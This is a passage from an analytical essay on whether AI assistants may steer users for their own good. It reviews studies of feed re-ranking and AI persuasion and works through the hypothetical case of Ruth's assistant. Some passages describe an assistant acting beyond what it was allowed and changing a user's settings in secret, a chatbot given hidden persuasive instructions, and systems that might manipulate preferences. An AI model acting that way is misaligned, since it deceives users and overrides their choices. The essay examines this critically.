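The target could also be whatever Omar would think once he understood how the feed had selected those activists for him. Only Omar can work that out. A platform could show him which accounts he found through the algorithm and ask which ones he wants to keep. This would address a lasting effect of the feed without anyone else deciding what he should think about immigration.

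Giacoletto accepts that there is no neutral choice environment to go back to, and concludes that governments should alter people's surroundings further to stop the manipulation from working. But the lack of a neutral environment is also a reason for caution. Someone who can't restore an earlier state has to choose a new one, and knowing that a feed did harm isn't enough to decide which.

### Hostile posts on X

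Several research teams have changed feeds for good ends and measured the effects. The clearest success is an experiment on X, published in *Science* in 2025. An earlier version of the article, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), describes how the researchers ran the experiment without the company's help. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that re-ranked their feeds as they scrolled. A language model scored each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features.

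After three days with an unchanged feed, some participants spent a week with hostile posts moved far down the feed, and others spent the week with extra hostile posts added. Each group had its own control group. The table shows the effects, measured on scales from 0 to 100, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, during the week | +3.2 (1.2 to 5.3) | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.6) |
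| Warmth towards the other party, afterwards | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Anger, during the week | −5.1 (−7.7 to −2.4) | +5.1 (2.1 to 8.2) |
| Sadness, during the week | −3.7 (−6.4 to −0.9) | +4.4 (1.0 to 7.8) |

Piccardi and colleagues calculate that the two-degree change in warmth, though small, equals about three years of the long-term change in American partisan feeling. The re-ranking had no significant effect on how much people used X. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that earlier trials found less because changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, whereas this experiment targeted animosity. His explanation supports the condition that a remedy should act on the specific influence that does the harm.

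The experiment is weaker evidence that X's algorithm caused the harm. It shows that hostile posts make people colder towards their opponents, but it doesn't measure how many of those posts people saw because of the algorithm. Piccardi and colleagues think X probably amplifies them, because political posts attract more engagement than others. But they found that hostile political posts attracted no more engagement than moderate ones. Some of the posts that the extension moved down may have come from accounts that participants had chosen to follow. The researchers surveyed people only until the day after the experiment, so it doesn't show how long the warmth lasted. The effects on anger and sadness were no longer significant in the final survey.

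The results also bear on the objection from power. About 74 percent of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, although they had all agreed to take part. A platform could probably re-rank posts this way without most users realising. The tool also worked in both directions, and adding about 11 hostile posts a day was enough to make people colder, so a company that can reduce hostility can also increase it.

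### News on YouTube

A YouTube trial compared a hidden remedy with an open one. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,142 frequent users and analysed the 1,188 who watched enough videos. For two weeks, one group had a browser extension that played news videos out of sight every ten minutes while the browser was open. YouTube treated these videos as part of the person's viewing history and recommended more news. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, with a link to YouTube's news section. A third group saw no changes.

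During those weeks, news made up about 19 percent of what the first group watched, compared with 4 percent in the control group. The banner had no significant effect. In the week after the treatment ended, the first group still watched 0.25 more news videos a day than the control group, down from about one more during the treatment. But watching more news had no detectable effect on people's political participation, their ability to tell true claims from false ones, their hostility towards the other party or their support for democratic norms. Two weeks may have been too short for such effects.

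The banner failed and the more intrusive measure worked, but this doesn't by itself justify the intrusive one, because people may have considered the banner and said no. It may have told them nothing new, since before the trial they already agreed strongly that news mattered, scoring 4.05 out of 5 on average. Or perhaps they hardly noticed it, or wanted to watch something else that evening. If a reminder counts as working only when people do what it recommends, every refusal becomes a reason for stronger steering. A fairer test is whether the gentler measure gave people a real opportunity to decide.

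It is also doubtful that the hidden videos were a remedy. Yu and colleagues argue that YouTube's algorithm directs people away from news, but they accept that most people come to such platforms for entertainment. They compare giving users only what they want to serving ice cream for breakfast and cake for dinner, and compare news to oatmeal and soup. They also cite evidence that users would like more factual content, and admit that their approach depends on ideals about what citizens should do. Adding news corrects a distortion to the extent that the algorithm hid news from people who wanted it, but for people who preferred football it is paternalism about their viewing, with some benefit to democracy if better-informed citizens vote better.

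### A campaign for sleep

The third experiment is uncomfortably close to Ruth's case. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign to get people to stop watching and go to sleep. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short, friendly reminders that it was late. Between one and five in the morning, the platform ranked these videos higher for a randomly selected tenth of its users, until each user had received one. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

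Late-night use *rose* by 14.75 percent during the campaign, and total use rose by 2.18 percent. These averages include everyone assigned to the campaign, though only 18 percent of them received a reminder, compared with 2 percent of the control group. For people who received one because of the campaign, the researchers estimate that late-night use rose by 93 percent. That is a very large effect for one video of less than half a minute, and the researchers also call the effects unusually large. Eight weeks later, late-night use across the whole campaign group was still 3.6 percent higher.

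The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Luo and colleagues think this happened because the recommender learned from people's reactions to the reminders. It had previously shown some users too little celebrity content to detect their interest in it. The reminders revealed that interest, and the system responded by recommending more of what such people tend to enjoy. Recommendations for games, anime and sports all increased, and remained higher after the campaign. Luo and colleagues infer this explanation from the pattern of results, and others are possible. The reminders may also have advertised the celebrities, and users became more likely to watch recommended content in almost every category.

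A remedy can therefore fail even when it is well meant, harmless in itself and aimed at the right problem. The platform added a message about sleep to a system that still rewarded engagement, and the system apparently used people's reactions to keep them watching. Ruth's assistant runs a similar risk with its quiet clips. If she watches rain falling on a tent every night, the video app may learn what to show her at midnight. Holding back notifications carries less of this risk, because it gives her nothing new to watch.

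### How far the remedy reaches

Suppose Ruth would have stopped watching at midnight without the feed's influence, but the feed kept her up until one. An assistant that got her to stop at midnight would have undone the feed's effect. Ruth's assistant instead had her asleep by half past eleven. The extra half hour doesn't counteract anything the feed did, so the company needs a different justification for it, presumably that more sleep is good for her. That justification is paternalistic, which the company hoped to avoid by calling the assistant a remedy.

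In practice, nobody knows that Ruth would have gone to bed at midnight without the feed. She might have gone at half past twelve, or stayed up until one with a book. The company therefore can't say how much of its steering is a remedy, and it has an incentive to blame the feed for as much of her tiredness as it can. A public body might estimate the harm more impartially, but it would still have only an average for people like Ruth.

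The justification also covers only the harm that gave rise to it. A feed that keeps Ruth awake doesn't entitle the assistant to improve her diet or her politics. The remedy should end when the harm does, which takes some care because steering can have lasting effects. In the YouTube trial, news still made up 19 percent of the first group's recommendations in the week after the extension had stopped playing videos. If Ruth deleted the video app, the assistant would have no notifications to hold back, and the only reason to keep dimming her screen would be someone else's belief that she should be asleep.

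## Is an AI steerer different from a feed or an advertisement?

In the argument from existing influence, Ruth's assistant counts as one more influence of a familiar kind. But an AI steerer may be more powerful than a feed, tailor its influence more closely to each person, or be harder to notice, leave or hold to account. If so, the fact that people tolerate feeds is a poor reason for them to tolerate the steerer. The comparison could also favour the AI, since an assistant can explain itself and ask Ruth what she wants, which a feed rarely does.

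### Sunstein's choice engines

The best-known proposal for benevolent AI steering is the choice engine. Sunstein's *Brave New World?* defines it as a tool, usually online, that uses some information about a person and her preferences to recommend what to choose. For example, someone who wants a laptop that costs under $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours gets a short list. Language models can already do this. In 2024 Sunstein told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and he thought its list of breeds was excellent.

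A choice engine that offers a list of dogs is simply helping, but it becomes paternalistic when it sets out to correct the chooser. Sunstein is mainly concerned about *internalities*, the harms people do to their future selves, often because *present bias* leads them to give the future too little weight. In one study he cites, car buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs like only 16 to 39 cents on the car's price. A choice engine could recommend a car that costs $800 more but saves $8,000 over ten years, even to someone who would never have considered it. It could also correct for unrealistic optimism, loss aversion, limited attention, an excessive preference for the status quo, and the effects of framing or of the first price a buyer sees.

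Sunstein wants AI to tailor its steering to each person because people differ. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks, for example, can reduce consumption among people with no self-control problem while doing much less for those who have one. In one large sample, the average person would have paid about a dollar not to see the warnings. A well-informed choice engine could help the people who need it and leave the others alone.

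An engine could also leave people more or less free to choose. An employer might enrol each worker in the pension plan that seems to suit her and let her switch. A moderately paternalistic engine would make plans with high fees harder to choose, for example by requiring extra clicks or asking whether she is sure. A highly paternalistic one would allow only the plan it rated best. Sunstein favours a high degree of free choice, but only as a presumption that large enough harms could override.

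Sunstein concedes several dangers. A choice engine that knows only someone's age and income may give crude advice. Language models show some human biases and may have new ones. Designers may want people's money or time. To show how easily they could get help, Sunstein asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling expensive cars, and it supplied ten techniques, including decoys and appeals to scarcity. He wants consumer protection law to cover choice engines, perhaps with restrictions on hidden fees and on options plainly worse than others on offer.

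In *Liberal AI*, Sunstein (2026) draws on Mill and Hayek to present choice engines as a way to serve the liberal commitment to autonomy and dignity. He repeats the warnings and adds that illiberal AI already exists.

A choice engine usually responds to a request, but Ruth made none. *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?*, an essay from the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for technologists, says the "saving grace" of language models is that people tend to ask them for recommendations, whereas feeds supply recommendations unasked. The essay also warns that this advantage shrinks once AI systems start to act for people, as Ruth's assistant did.

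### How persuasive is conversational AI?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 language models about a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. The most persuasive model moved opinions by almost 12 points more than a control conversation did. Conversation was 41 and 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word written message for the two models that the researchers tested in both formats.

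People are also persuasive in conversation, but AI seems to be better at it. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, paid them to prepare, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. In a separate study, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

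The AI's advantage came largely from how much it could write. When the researchers limited its replies to about 50 words and delayed each one by about a minute and a half, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This is partly reassuring, because giving people information is a more respectful way to influence them than exploiting their weaknesses, provided the information is true. But in the 2025 experiments, the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

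A steerer may care more about what people do than about what they think. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing came mainly from people who already supported the cause. An AI might likewise help Ruth to sleep earlier, but only if she already wanted to.

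Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, had AI models argue for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. The conversations had larger effects on people's preferences than video advertisements typically have. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

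### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

In most of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a topic the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with standard features such as web search and voice input, and 3,160 people took part in the trial after using it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of them had a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It was supposed to do this only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

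After five weeks, only a third of the people with the biased version had encountered the subject of basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, but 40 percent still never encountered the subject. On average, the biased version moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. At the end of the trial, some people who had used the ordinary version had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, which moved their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

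| Influence | Attitude measured | Effect in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Political advertisements on Facebook, six weeks (Allcott and colleagues) | Favourability towards Trump | None detected; above 0.024 ruled out |
| X's algorithmic feed, seven weeks (Gauthier and colleagues) | Policy and news | 0.12 |
| Secretly biased chatbot, eight weeks (Velez and colleagues) | Basic income | 0.034 |
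| One openly persuasive conversation (Velez and colleagues) | Basic income | 0.36 |

The comparison is rough because the studies asked different people about different subjects, but it counts against the simple claim that AI influences people more than a feed does. The secretly biased chatbot had a smaller effect than X's algorithm, and Velez and colleagues liken the chatbot's effect to that of campaign advertisements. AI's advantage depends on getting people into a sustained conversation about the subject.

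The effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely made the argument, but even among people who received it because of the secret instructions, the estimated effect was only about 0.07. The chatbot's remarks on basic income were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open condition. The researchers had also told it to be discreet, and they changed only its instructions, not its training. A company willing to do more might have a larger effect.

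Some of the effect of a conversation lasts for weeks. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. In an additional test by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot spoke favourably about social media, and about 60 percent of its effect remained after three weeks. Neither study followed people long enough to show whether any of the change was permanent.

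The biased chatbot's main difficulty was that it had to wait for someone to mention money or jobs. Ruth's assistant had an opportunity every night at eleven, and it could change the settings on her phone without convincing her of anything. In that respect it is more like a pension default, which can have a large effect on people who never think about it. An assistant that manages someone's day can set many such defaults and also argue for them, and experiments on conversation alone can't show how strong that combination would be.

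### Steering that adapts to one person

Fruit placed at eye level nudges every customer in the same way, and its position stays fixed. In 2017, the legal scholar Karen Yeung introduced the term *hypernudge* for steering that uses a constant flow of data to tailor itself to each person and adjust as she responds. A navigation app does this when it reroutes a driver who has missed a turning. Ruth's video feed was a hypernudge long before her assistant started dimming the screen. The assistant differs from the feed in how much data it can use, since it has access to her messages and calendar as well as what she watches.

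Mills and Sætra (2022) explain in *The autonomous choice architect* why software can take over this work. They say a choice architect decides which option to promote and how to promote it, based on which combination is likely to best achieve a given objective. Facebook's feed already made such selections when it picked about 300 of about 1,500 posts a day for a typical user.

Suppose Ruth's assistant had five techniques and could use each at four times in the evening. It could try all 20 combinations and keep whichever got her to sleep earliest. That might be a ten o'clock message that made her feel guilty about yawning in meetings, even though nobody at the company had decided to make her feel guilty. Mills and Sætra insist that people remain responsible for such systems, and this seems right, because the company chose the objective and let the software experiment on her. Such a system might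 even learn to change what she wants if that made its target easier to reach.

The evidence suggests that personalisation is less alarming than it sounds. In the 2025 experiments, giving a model information about the user added only about 0.4 points to its effect, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI on five consecutive days. Some of the models remembered earlier conversations or had a summary of the person's survey answers. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the AI seemed more than personalisation did, although personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information.

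But these studies mostly tested whether personal information makes an AI's words more effective. They didn't test whether an assistant could learn when someone is tired, which settings they never check, or which friends they listen to. It is too early to conclude that personalisation hardly matters for steering that relies on such knowledge.

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, has a different worry about personalization. People can compare notes and complain together about a warning label they all receive, but not about nudges that differ for each person. Koralus imagines that they would get only a general notice that their AI "may contain nudges in the public interest", which would be about as useful as a cookie banner. So the feature that Sunstein values most in choice engines makes it harder for the public to check them.

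Koralus also asks who would willingly buy an assistant that confronted them with gruesome warnings, and concludes that many AI nudges make sense only under central control. This goes a little far, since people do buy unpleasant tools that help them, such as alarm clocks. But the question is useful for judging any steerer, because a tool that nobody would choose for themselves probably serves someone else's interests.

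### Can people tell that it is happening?

An advertisement usually looks like one, and most users of a feed know that something has ranked it, even if they don't know how. A chatbot can put a sales pitch inside what looks like impartial advice. In the e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues, only 22 percent of readers noticed any bias when the chatbot was trying to sell them sponsored books without a label. When the researchers told it to hide what it was doing, only 15 percent did.

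Hiding the steering weakened it. The share of readers who picked a sponsored book fell from 61 to 41 percent, though that was still about twice what chance would produce. Velez and colleagues similarly found that people with the secretly biased chatbot rated it as slightly more biased than others rated the ordinary one, and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that wants to steer people secretly may therefore have to settle for a weaker effect. This protects people on average, but does little for someone who hasn't noticed the steering.

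An honest AI adviser could be more transparent than any feed. If Ruth asked why all her clips had become so quiet, the assistant could say it had noticed her missed mornings, and she could reply that she had been ill. She could also state her own goals and ask it to follow those instead. A video feed that keeps her awake gives her no comparable chance to argue. But the reasons an AI gives may not be its real ones, so users need a way to check them.

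Velez and colleagues think outsiders could do much of the checking. Secret persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes, so auditors could send the same questions regularly and look for changes. This would work well against a company that gave everyone the same biased answers, but less well against steering that adapts to each person, because an auditor with a new account would never see how an assistant behaves after reading Ruth's messages for a year. Salvi and colleagues note that auditing is hard without access to a system's objectives and logs. For an assistant that acts on a phone, a simple start would be a list of every setting it had changed and why, so that Ruth could read it and reverse any of the changes.

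### Leaving, and being able to leave

With an assistant, unlike most social media, Ruth can switch without persuading her friends to move with her. She may also be able to take her preferences along. Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used AI to bring a document in which their previous assistant described them, so that the new assistant could continue from where the old one had stopped.

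Ruth could find it harder to give up an AI assistant than a video app. If she deletes the app, she loses some entertainment, but her assistant also runs her calendar and answers her messages. She might put up with a lot of unwanted advice about bedtimes to keep that help, much as people stay in a job despite an interfering manager.

The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies to Sunstein that although a choice engine always lets people opt out, opting out well takes judgement, which Mill thought people develop by making choices. Someone who lets an engine pick her car, her insurance and her career may do well each time but slowly lose the ability to choose without it. The better the engine, the more sensible it seems to defer to it, and the less practice she gets. She would also be less able to notice if the engine started to serve someone else's interests.

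The essay supports this with a study of high-school students, who did 48 percent better on practice problems with ChatGPT but 17 percent worse in an exam without it. The study is good evidence that people can fail to learn a skill when a machine does the task for them, but weaker evidence that adults will lose judgement they already have. The design of the tool also matters a lot, since a version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss. People delegate plenty of decisions without becoming helpless, and someone who spends less time comparing insurance policies may have more time for choices that matter to her.

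The essay's argument is stronger on the question of who decides what counts as a bias. If Ruth stays up because she enjoys the quiet, an engine could classify this as present bias or as a reasonable taste for late evenings. Ruth could make that decision herself if the engine asked her, and Sunstein allows for versions in which people say what they care about, so the essay goes too far in claiming that the engine must always decide. But an engine that never asks has to decide for her, and she may come to see herself as it classifies her.

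Koralus proposes a Socratic assistant that asks questions and helps people examine their reasons. It would give Ruth practice in making her own decisions. But questions can also steer people, and at eleven at night she may not want to be questioned about her bedtime.

### What AI companies tell their models to do

Some AI companies have published rules on how their models may influence users. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks them to influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and never by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases. It treats influence that a model wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. It also says the models should care about users' long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and should respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. OpenAI's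 Model Spec, in the versions published in 2025, forbids its assistant to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of its own, and counts concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as forms of steering.

Ruth's assistant would clearly have broken Anthropic's rules, because it changed her behaviour without telling her and treated her bedtime as its own business. Whether it would have broken OpenAI's rule about agendas is less clear, since the agenda was arguably the company's and not the assistant's. Either way, the rules are much closer to the antipaternalist's position than to the company's. Two leading AI developers evidently don't think the existence of feeds justifies letting their models manipulate people for their own good.

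Published rules also give outsiders a standard to hold a company to, which is an advantage over a feed whose objectives are secret. But each company writes its own rules and can change them, and a model may not follow them. In May 2025, as Velez and colleagues recount, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. People noticed at once because the behaviour was so strange, but a subtler change might have lasted longer.

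Users can't easily verify a company's good intentions from its advice. Suppose an assistant usually gives Ruth the best advice for her, but each recommendation has a 1 in 20 chance of being whatever pays the company most. If she carefully checks ten recommendations, there is about a 60 percent chance (0.95<sup>10</sup>) that she finds nothing wrong. She would then have good reason to think the assistant was useful, but not that it always acted in her interest. The company could also save its self-interested advice for large purchases, or wait until she had stopped checking.

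### The objection from domination

Suppose, though, that the company is benevolent and always will be. According to the republican tradition, it may still wrong Ruth by having power over her that she can't check. The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the example of a slave whose kind master never interferes. The master's kindness makes the slave's life better, but the slave is still unfree because the master could interfere whenever he liked, and the slave has to rely on his continued goodwill.

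Ruth is not a slave, and she can switch her assistant off. But while she uses it, the company can change the assistant's goals without asking or even telling her. *Brave New Nudge* compares choice engines to the "tutelary power" that Alexis de Tocqueville feared in democracies, a mild and far-seeing authority that looks after people and keeps them in permanent childhood.

The objection applies to feeds as well. A few companies run the largest feeds, and users have little control over how they work. But an assistant extends the same kind of power to more of a person's life. The feed influenced Ruth while she was watching videos, whereas her assistant can influence her whatever she uses her phone for. It may also displace other influences. Advertisers compete for her attention and often contradict one another, but if she asks one assistant about everything, she may hear only one side. An instruction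 from its developer could then change the advice millions of people receive on the same day.

Checks on this power could answer much of the objection. Ruth might be able to see and change what the assistant aims for, reverse anything it does, and take her data elsewhere. Independent auditors could inspect its instructions, and a regulator could punish the company for secret changes. With these checks, the assistant might dominate her less than her video feed does. But the case for the assistant would then depend on the checks, and the feed's existence doesn't help provide them.

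People's past tolerance of feeds could at most excuse an influence of about the same strength and scope. If Ruth has put up with software that competes for an hour of her evening, it doesn't follow that she must put up with software that can rearrange her day.

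## Does it help if people want to be steered?

Suppose Ruth had asked her assistant in advance to help her be asleep by half past eleven on work nights, and had allowed it to dim the screen, hold back notifications and suggest quieter clips. The assistant would then do the same things as in the original story, but this would arguably no longer be paternalism, because Dworkin's paternalist acts without the other person's consent. Nobody calls an alarm clock paternalistic for waking people who would rather sleep, because they set it themselves.

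The company would also no longer need to mention the video feed, since Ruth's request would justify the steering whether or not anyone else had steered her. But it is hard to decide what counts as a request, because Ruth may want one thing on a Sunday afternoon and another at eleven at night.

### Limits that people set for themselves

Many people want this kind of help. For *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and used a phone app to record how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. A randomly chosen group could also use the app to set daily limits, which took effect the next day and couldn't be immediately overridden by most of them. Although nobody paid them to, 78 percent set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Over twelve weeks, the group used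 these apps for 22 minutes a day less than the control group, or 16 percent less. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

Sugden wanted to see how many people use tools to restrain themselves. The share of participants who used the screen-time tool is far higher than the 0.1 percent of gamblers who locked their accounts each week. But the surveys guided participants through setting limits that matched their ideal screen time, and the researchers expect that offering the tool alone would have achieved less.

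They also paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. It was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests that using the apps is partly a habit. The researchers combined both results in a model and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. This estimate depends on the model's assumptions. It is higher than the 22 minutes they measured because each extra minute also strengthens the habit.

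People vary widely around these averages. In *Digital addiction* (2026), a later policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song report that about 42 percent of participants didn't want to change how long they spent on their phones, while about 40 percent wanted to cut it by more than a fifth. They estimate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of phone use a day for 22 percent of people and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. These results support offering help rather than imposing it, because an assistant that steered everyone away from their phones would steer many people who were content with how much they used them.

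### What people click on and what they say they want

People can also dislike what an algorithm picks for them without wanting to spend less time on it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers collected the first ten tweets in each person's algorithmic feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants saw these in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown others like it.

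Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's experiments had found that the algorithmic feed made people spend more time on the site. The gap between what holds people's attention and what they say they want is therefore clearest for politics, and it doesn't show that people reject algorithmic feeds in general.

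Following people's stated wishes has drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what participants said they wanted, the resulting feed had less anger and partisanship, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and compared the answers with the values expressed in their feeds. They measured the match with a rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. People's own values had a correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with those the algorithm amplified. The mismatch was larger for Democrats,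 and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

The likely reason is that people sometimes reply to posts because they object to them. Participants' likes and reposts matched their values fairly well, but their replies matched them much less closely. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so someone who argues with a post may get more posts like it. The researchers haven't tested this explanation directly, but it illustrates why an assistant that learns only from behaviour may misread what a person wants.

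### Preferences about preferences

Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin, in their 2022 paper on meta-preferences, propose that recommender systems should learn what people think of their own preferences. Someone with a guilty pleasure, for example, enjoys a film but wishes she didn't. Ashton and Franklin write that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A system that got him to enjoy mushrooms would change his preferences, but in a way he would welcome.

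This resembles Frankfurt's second-order desires, but Ashton and Franklin add preferences about how one's preferences change. The mushroom hater might be happy to acquire the taste by trying recipes but furious to acquire it through subliminal advertisements.

Franklin and colleagues therefore distinguish preference change in general, which happens to everyone, from permissible change and from manipulation. For a change to be permissible, the person should want to have the new preference and accept how she came to have it. Learning usually qualifies, while induced addiction doesn't. Ashton and Franklin describe manipulation as an outsider deliberately changing someone's preferences without permission, and they think it can happen even when the person knows how it works. By this standard, Ruth's original assistant may have moved her towards a preference she wanted, but by a method she had never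 accepted.

Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers in advance. It could also tell users what it has inferred about them, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let them correct it. Software could fairly easily show its inferences and accept corrections, but asking for consent would require predicting how a single clip will change someone's tastes, which researchers can't yet do. Few people would put up with a question before every clip, either. Ruth's request is more practical because it covers a general aim and a few methods.

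However, Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If Ruth vaguely wishes she were an early riser but loves the hour after midnight, an assistant that acted on the wish would serve her badly. They also note that some people feel their true preferences emerge in emotional moments, so the request made calmly on Sunday isn't necessarily the more authentic one.

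### Choosing when to choose

Constantly asking people what they want can also be disrespectful, because some of them would rather not decide. Sunstein (2024) uses "second-order agency" to mean deciding whether and when to make one's own choices. People exercise it when they leave a decision to a doctor, an employer or an algorithm because they find choosing a burden. If an institution makes them choose anyway, Sunstein calls this "choice-requiring paternalism". Forbidding people to delegate decisions to AI would therefore also be paternalistic.

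Sunstein's *Choosing Not to Choose* (2014) argues that whether to delegate a decision depends largely on how much effort it takes and how much harm mistakes would do. Screen brightness is a good candidate for delegation, since adjusting it is tedious and mistakes do little harm. Sunstein also defends choosing for oneself, because it helps people learn and develop their own values. When he asked people about "predictive shopping", in which sellers use data on past choices to anticipate what customers want, most preferred to choose for themselves.

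Second-order agency justifies steering people only in matters they have actually delegated. In the original story, Ruth had let her assistant handle her calendar and messages, but not her bedtime. A clause in the terms of service would hardly have changed this. Varshney (2020), in *Respect for Human Autonomy in Recommender Systems*, notes that users usually don't give informed consent to these systems and often face take-it-or-leave-it terms.

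### Consent before, during and after

Even a real request can conflict with what the person says later. At ten past eleven one night in March, Ruth wants another clip and tells the assistant to leave the screen alone. In June, after months of good sleep, she says she is glad it helped. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar conflict, in which Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to forget that and order fast food.

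Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob and the conspiracy theories shows how much the assessment of influence depends on when someone makes it. Bob originally values each exposure to conspiracy theories at −100, but once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he values it at +100. Suppose the system exposes him three times and he converts after the first. By his original preferences, the total is −300. By the preferences he has at each moment, it is −100 + 100 + 100, or +100. By his final preferences, it is +300. A system that aims for his approval afterwards therefore has what they call "carte blanche" to influence him.

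Always following the original preferences isn't safe either. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would have kept him one, even if he later wanted to stop. If every version of Bob has to agree to what the system does, it may be unable to do anything.

People's approval after the fact is the weakest basis for steering them. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, imagines a man who prefers to remain childless, but the government nudges him into adopting. He bonds with the child and is glad he adopted, so the nudge passes Sunstein and Thaler's "as judged by themselves" standard, but Pettigrew thinks it was illegitimate. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, accept that the standard gives no unique answer for such life-changing decisions, because people might be happy with either outcome. The stakes are much lower for Ruth's bedtime, but an assistant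 that changes what she values could produce her approval in the same way.

Pettigrew also distinguishes being glad you made a choice from being glad that someone nudged you into it. In the original story, Ruth was glad of the sleep but annoyed by the assistant, so even her later judgment didn't clearly favour the company.

Approval during the influence is unreliable too. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements or actions that didn't reflect their own values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received more approval than average.

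Ratings fell well below average when there was evidence that users' judgements or actions had actually gone against their values. For example, some users had sent messages the AI wrote for them and regretted it. But ratings stayed above average when users had adopted false beliefs. This is unsurprising, since people can regret a message they recognise as out of character but don't usually know which of their beliefs are false.

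An objection deserves more weight than approval here. If Ruth says in June that she is happy, the assistant's influence may be part of the reason, whereas if she says she hates being managed, she does so despite that influence. Her complaint on the Thursday in March is harder to interpret, because it may be a change of mind or just the temptation she had asked for help with.

### Does the regress ever stop?

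The January request seems the best of the three, as long as Ruth can withdraw it. But she made it after years of watching the video feed, which may have influenced what she wants to want. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could first change a user's meta-preferences and then change the user's preferences with apparent permission. Asking Ruth what she thinks of her meta-preferences doesn't help, because a system could influence that opinion too.

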